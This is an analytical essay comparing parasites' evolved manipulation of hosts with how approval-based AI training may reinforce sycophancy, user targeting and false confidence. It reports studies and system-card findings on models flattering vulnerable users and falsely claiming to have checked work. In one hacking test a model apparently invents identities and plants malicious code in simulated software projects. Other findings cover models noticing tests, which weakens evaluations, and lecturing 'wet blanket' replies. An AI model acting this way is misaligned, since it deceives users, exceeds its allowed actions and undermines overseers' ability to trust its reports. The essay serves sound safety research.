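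The same notes could make a model more careful. The larger models in the 2026 replication became less harmful in the therapist role when the input openly described a user as vulnerable, and the word "gullible" seems to have slowed the learning of harmful replies in the 2024 study. Whether this information makes a model more or less harmful depends on its initial safety training and on what the reward favours.

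Williams and Carroll compare extreme personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker normally plants the trigger deliberately, but here a user's own profile could become the trigger because that user's feedback trained the model to respond to it. Williams and Carroll expect the problem to be worse if a developer gave each user a separate set of added weights trained only on that person's ratings. A vulnerable user would then supply all of the feedback instead of 2% of it. The uniform harmful rule would average +1, and the model would not have to infer anything about the user.

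## Whether the differences raise or lower the chance of unintended manipulation

Some differences between natural selection and training make manipulation easier for a model to acquire, and others make it easier for people to stop. A single verdict would hide this, because the occurrence, severity and spread of manipulation can change independently. Occurrence is whether training reinforces a manipulative habit at all, severity is how much the habit harms each person it affects, and spread is how many people it affects.

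Suppose a model could learn two habits, with invented figures for each. Mild flattery has a 60% chance of becoming established, does 1 unit of harm per person and reaches 100 million people, so its expected harm is 60 million units. Encouraging gamblers to keep gambling has a 5% chance, does 1,000 units of harm per person and reaches 2 million people, so its expected harm is 100 million units. A change to training that halved the chance of flattery and doubled the chance of the gambling habit would roughly halve the number of people expected to encounter manipulation, but it would raise the total expected harm from 160 million units to 230 million.

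The main differences from parasites affect the three quantities roughly as follows:

| Difference from parasites | Occurrence | Severity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person influenced also gives the score | Higher | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Replies can depend on who the user is | Higher if the cues are good | Higher for the people targeted | Lower, since other users see nothing |
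| Most rewards arrive within one conversation | Lower for slow tactics, unchanged for flattery | Probably lower | Little direct effect |
| All users meet the same weights | Unchanged on average | Unchanged | All or nothing |
| The developer can restore an older model | Unchanged during training | Lower, because extreme cases stand out | Lower for habits that somebody notices |

### The case that training produces more manipulation

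This argument compares a model trained on approval with a parasite lineage that would gain from changing its host's behaviour. It has four premises:

- The score comes from the person whom the reply influences, or from a model of such people.
- Some replies that exploit a weakness in judgement earn more than honest replies do.
- The model can already produce such replies.
- Training can find small advantages, including advantages that only some users provide.

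If all four conditions hold, training will reinforce some manipulation unless something stops it. This differs from parasite evolution mostly because the model already has the abilities it would use, while a worm lineage may need a suitable mutation first.

Recent evidence supports the premise that exploitation is rewarded. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants and 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had found the poster in the wrong, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts users described, such as forging a signature. Participants preferred the agreeable models, even though a single agreeable exchange made them up to 28% less willing to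 apologise or repair a conflict.

The Reddit comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned, so the human approval rate was bound to be near zero. A neutral, machine-like tone had the same effect on participants as a friendly one, so warm wording does not explain the effect, although preferring validation may not be a weakness, since a person in the middle of a quarrel may reasonably want some warmth. Telling people that an AI had written the reply did not reduce the effect either. The experiment does not show whether the participants' first view of the conflict was the better one, and some may have had nothing to apologise for.

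The premise about small advantages is weaker, because chance can hide the small advantage of a rare habit and a model needs good cues to target the right users. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, a model did learn such a habit when only 2% of simulated users rewarded it, but it had notes that stated those users' weakness outright.

Training can produce manipulation under the conditions that Williams and Carroll set up on purpose, but companies publish little about how often commercial training meets those conditions.

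### The case that it produces less

The opposite argument also has four premises:

- Most rewards arrive within a conversation, so training does not reinforce tactics that pay off weeks later.
- A model can score well honestly, whereas some parasites have to change their host's behaviour to reproduce.
- Developers watch their models and retrain them.
- Automatic tests now supply the score in much of RL.

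Training AI on short-term rewards protects against slowly built dependence but not against flattery, and a single conversation can do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots wrote complete scripts for users' personal decisions, which the users appeared to follow word for word.

A hairworm cannot breed unless its insect host enters water, whereas a model can often win full approval honestly, for example by giving the right date for an event. But this removes the incentive to manipulate only on prompts where no trick beats honesty, however well honesty does on average. Suppose that on 80% of prompts an honest reply wins approval 80% of the time and no trick does better. On the other 20%, such as requests to judge a weak novel, honesty wins approval 50% of the time and flattery 75%. A model that is always honest wins approval 74% of the time overall, while one that flatters only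 on the second group wins it 79% of the time, so training favours the flattering model. Honesty's success on most prompts still limits flattery to fewer conversations.

Correction works well when the developer knows the bias and its size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports medical benchmark scores adjusted for length, since long answers can gain points without being more useful. On the professional version of the benchmark, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The model's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. Nobody has a comparable figure for a reassuring tone, so a developer who wanted to deduct for it would have to guess.

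Tests have not replaced human judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", or choosing between replies. A model can also mislead people about work that a test has scored. OpenAI measures how often its models make false statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claiming to have checked something when they have not. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as the newer Astra.

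Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, present a harder case for the premise. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking problems, and in some runs Astra went outside the assignment and attacked open-source software projects. It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers and made useful contributions to build trust before submitting malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

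The score in such a task did not depend on anyone's approval. Deceiving people was a way to complete the task, much as a bird eating the host is a step in the worm's life cycle. Whether this counts as unintended manipulation in the sense used here depends on whether training had reinforced the tactic, which the test cannot show. The software projects and their developers were also simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. Still, although replacing approval with tests removes the reason to influence the judge, the result weakens the claim that it removes the reason to influence anyone else.

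### The case that parasites support neither conclusion

On this view, it is a mistake to argue over whether the differences raise or lower the chance of unintended manipulation, for three reasons. Nobody knows how often parasite lineages that would gain from manipulation evolve it, because there is no usable count of such lineages. Evolution and AI training also differ in what sets the rate, such as the supply of variants and the noise in each round. Finally, some differences raise the chance and others lower it, by unknown amounts, so the net effect could be in either direction.

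Manipulation evolved in many unrelated parasites, which we know without counting the lineages that never evolved it. This should change someone's estimate for AI only modestly, because it would be likely whether blind optimisation finds influence easily whenever influence is advantageous or only under rare conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated evolution of manipulation had a 95% chance under the first hypothesis and a 60% chance under the second. The second figure is still fairly high because evolution had so many lineages and so much time. Someone who began at 50% for the first hypothesis should then move to 61%. Suppose instead that an experiment on a language model had a 90% chance of producing manipulation under the first hypothesis and a 30% chance under the second. If it did produce manipulation, the same person should move from 50% to 75%. Other reasonable numbers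 would also make the parasites modest evidence.

This disagreement is related to a larger dispute over what evolution shows about training by gradient descent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for taking evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured human ancestors by one criterion, the number of surviving descendants, but people use contraception and pursue many things that do nothing for their genes. Yudkowsky infers that optimising a system very hard for a simple target does not produce a system that cares about the target. Soares adds that human abilities came to work far outside the conditions in which they evolved, while the pull towards reproduction did not carry over as well. He expects advanced AI to go through a similar change, which he calls the sharp left turn.

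Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training. In the argument he opposes, evolution was an outer process that built a much faster inner one, the human mind, and gradient training will do the same inside an AI. Pope attributes the human case to a limitation peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, over billions of small steps, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, leaving only a slight shift in gene frequencies. Humans pulled ahead when culture let them keep what each generation had learned. Gradient training already keeps every update in the weights, so an inner process could not speed up learning by preserving what would otherwise be lost. Pope concludes that people should not use evolution to forecast the pace of AI, even as an illustration.

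Some of Pope's critics said that his post misdescribes evolutionary history, since other animals also pass on learned skills. Others objected to his standard of evidence. They argued that understanding the mechanism behind one case does not make the case irrelevant, and that excluding every precedent with a slightly different mechanism would leave forecasters with almost none. Pope's objection concerns how fast abilities grow, so it does not by itself answer Yudkowsky's point about targets, which would hold even if AI progress were perfectly smooth.

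Neither Pope's argument nor Soares's fits parasites well. The worm's influence on the pillbug seems to owe nothing to what any worm learns during its life, so the handicap Pope describes hardly matters for it, and the worm has no inner learner for Soares's argument to apply to. Pope's demand to look at mechanisms is still useful here. Worms came to manipulate their hosts through variation, success that depended on influence, and retention of whatever succeeded, and approval training has all three. How long this took depended on the supply of useful mutations, genetic drift and the number of generations, none of which carries over to AI training. The parasite record can therefore support the claim that such a process is able to produce manipulation, but it doesn't support inferences about the rate. Arguments that the differences make unintended manipulation more or less likely need evidence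 about models.

### Four factors under two kinds of training

One way to see where the arguments collide is to multiply four factors for a single manipulative habit:

P = (reward depends on the target's judgement) × (behaviour within reach) × (advantage detectable) × (no correction)

P is the chance that a released model has the habit and still has it three months later. Each factor is the probability of one event, given that the earlier ones occurred. In the first regime, the developer trains directly on users' ratings. In the second, the developer combines ratings with automatic tests and graders, and checks for known problems before release. All the numbers are illustrative.

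| Factor | Raw user ratings | Mixed signals with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the target's judgement | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Behaviour within reach | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Advantage detectable | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No correction within three months | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Product | 34% | 3.6% |

The mixed regime comes out about ten times safer. Three factors multiply to produce that gap: 2.5 from correction, 2.4 from the source of the reward and 1.6 from detectability. The model's reach contributes nothing, since pretraining is the same in both regimes.

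This split depends on the numbers chosen, so it is more informative to ask how uncertain each factor is. Varying one factor at a time in the mixed regime gives:

| Factor varied | Range | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the target's judgement | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Behaviour within reach | 0.7 to 1 | 2.8% to 4% |
| Advantage detectable | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| No correction | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.9% to 14% |

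Correction changes the estimate most, by a factor of 16, because its value depends on how visible the habit is. GPT-4o's blatant flattery in April 2025 lasted days, so 0.05 seems fair for a habit that obvious, while a mild bias towards telling worried people what they hope to hear could plausibly survive for a year. Under raw ratings, the two ends of that range give 3.4% for the obvious habit and 55% for the subtle one. A subtle habit in the careful regime (14%) is thus about four times as likely to last as an obvious one in the careless regime.

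The factors also differ between natural selection and training. For a worm lineage that would benefit from manipulation, reach is probably the smallest factor, and correction by the hosts is weak. Training pushes reach towards 1 and then relies on correction to bring the product back down. The argument that unintended manipulation is less likely in AI therefore depends mainly on developers' ability to notice it.

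An advantage large enough for training to pick up easily may also be large enough for testers to notice, in which case a high third factor in the multiplication should go with a low fourth one. The result also covers only one habit. If 20 different habits each had a 3.6% chance of lasting and were independent, the chance that at least one lasted would be 52%. They are not independent, because they face the same raters and the same tests, and if they all lasted or failed together, the chance would stay at 3.6%. The real chance is somewhere between these two figures. The calculation also leaves out severity, so it doesn't show which of the surviving habits would matter.

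### What developers report about their newest models

The most detailed public evidence on whether developers notice manipulation is in system cards, the reports that developers publish on the abilities and safety of their own new models. Developers also choose most of the tests. Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model has the best scores so far on its automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated situations. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number of situations at roughly 2,000 and reports improvement on nearly every measure. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested the model before release, and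 Anthropic concedes that its testing still has limits. Anthropic had already reported that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or lecture the user too much.

A good sycophancy score can hide rare but severe behaviour, depending on how the audit computes it. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the audit tool rates a model from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better, and the rating combines how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is. If the published figure is an average over situations, a model that flatters slightly in every situation and gets a 2 each time scores 2.0. A model that behaves perfectly in 98% of situations and gets a 9 in the other 2% scores about 1.2. The second model looks better, although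 its behaviour more closely resembles the targeting of vulnerable users in Williams and Carroll's experiment.

Some testers have seen behaviour that the scores did not reflect. Anthropic's expert testers described Opus 4.7 as prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", yet its sycophancy scores were close to those of earlier models. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that Opus 5.5 offers corrections when asked but consistently gives way when he objects, apparently by looking for a reading on which the user is right. Because it does so without gushing, he expects the sycophancy measure to miss it.

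*Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (Horn, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that recent models, including Opus 5.5, add small disagreements by reflex, whether or not the claim deserves them. Horn wonders whether this comes from efforts to avoid sycophancy. Each complaint is one person's impression, and both could be true, since a model could quibble in its first reply and yield in its third. If Horn's guess is right, penalising agreement has trained models to appear independent, which is easier than training them to be independent.

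False confidence may be the better thing to watch, because it follows from the premise that raters reward what they cannot check. Anthropic found "a surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. A model with the best audit scores of its time could therefore still have the kind of fault that approval training would be expected to leave behind, though these findings do not show that human preferences caused the overconfidence.

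Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well the model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. A version with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than the larger Mythos 5.1. The test measures what the model could do for someone who wants to manipulate people, so it bears on the reach factor, which was already close to 1. It doesn't measure whether the released model manipulates its own users.

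OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with Anthropic's. Astra broke the company's rules on emotional reliance less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. When a task required a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Milder flags, which include overstated confidence, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. This is the largest of these comparisons, but it covers only coding, where the Claude.ai study found the least potential for distorting people's judgement. A similar comparison using conversations about illness or a failing marriage would be more informative about manipulation, but harder to build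 because a monitor has no way to tell what the honest answer was.

OpenAI's test of factual accuracy has a similar blind spot. It uses conversations in which users had flagged an error, so it leaves out errors that users believed. Astra repeated the flagged errors much less often than Sol, but a model could improve steadily on this test and remain just as convincing when it is wrong in ways that people do not catch.

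Most of these tests also rely on a model behaving the same way when it recognises a test. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it suspected it was being evaluated. Astra did so in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion, OpenAI found that Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is some evidence that test awareness did not cause the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

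Apollo Research, an outside group that had three days to test Astra for strategic deception, found that Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in about 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi similarly suspects that Opus 5's record scores on alignment and welfare tests mainly show that the model is excellent at taking tests.

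There is less evidence from outside the companies, and it is less encouraging. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a study in which Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models now rarely invent references. Three weaknesses grew, including the tendency to agree with the user.

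Users can easily check an invented reference and complain about it, but they rarely complain when a model agrees with them. If that explains the pattern, developers are correcting the errors users notice and leaving flattery alone because users like it, and the no-correction factor for subtle flattery should be closer to 0.8 than 0.2. The study could also have included older models that companies have since replaced, and its trend may not hold for Opus 5.5 or Astra, whose developers report improvement on their own tests.
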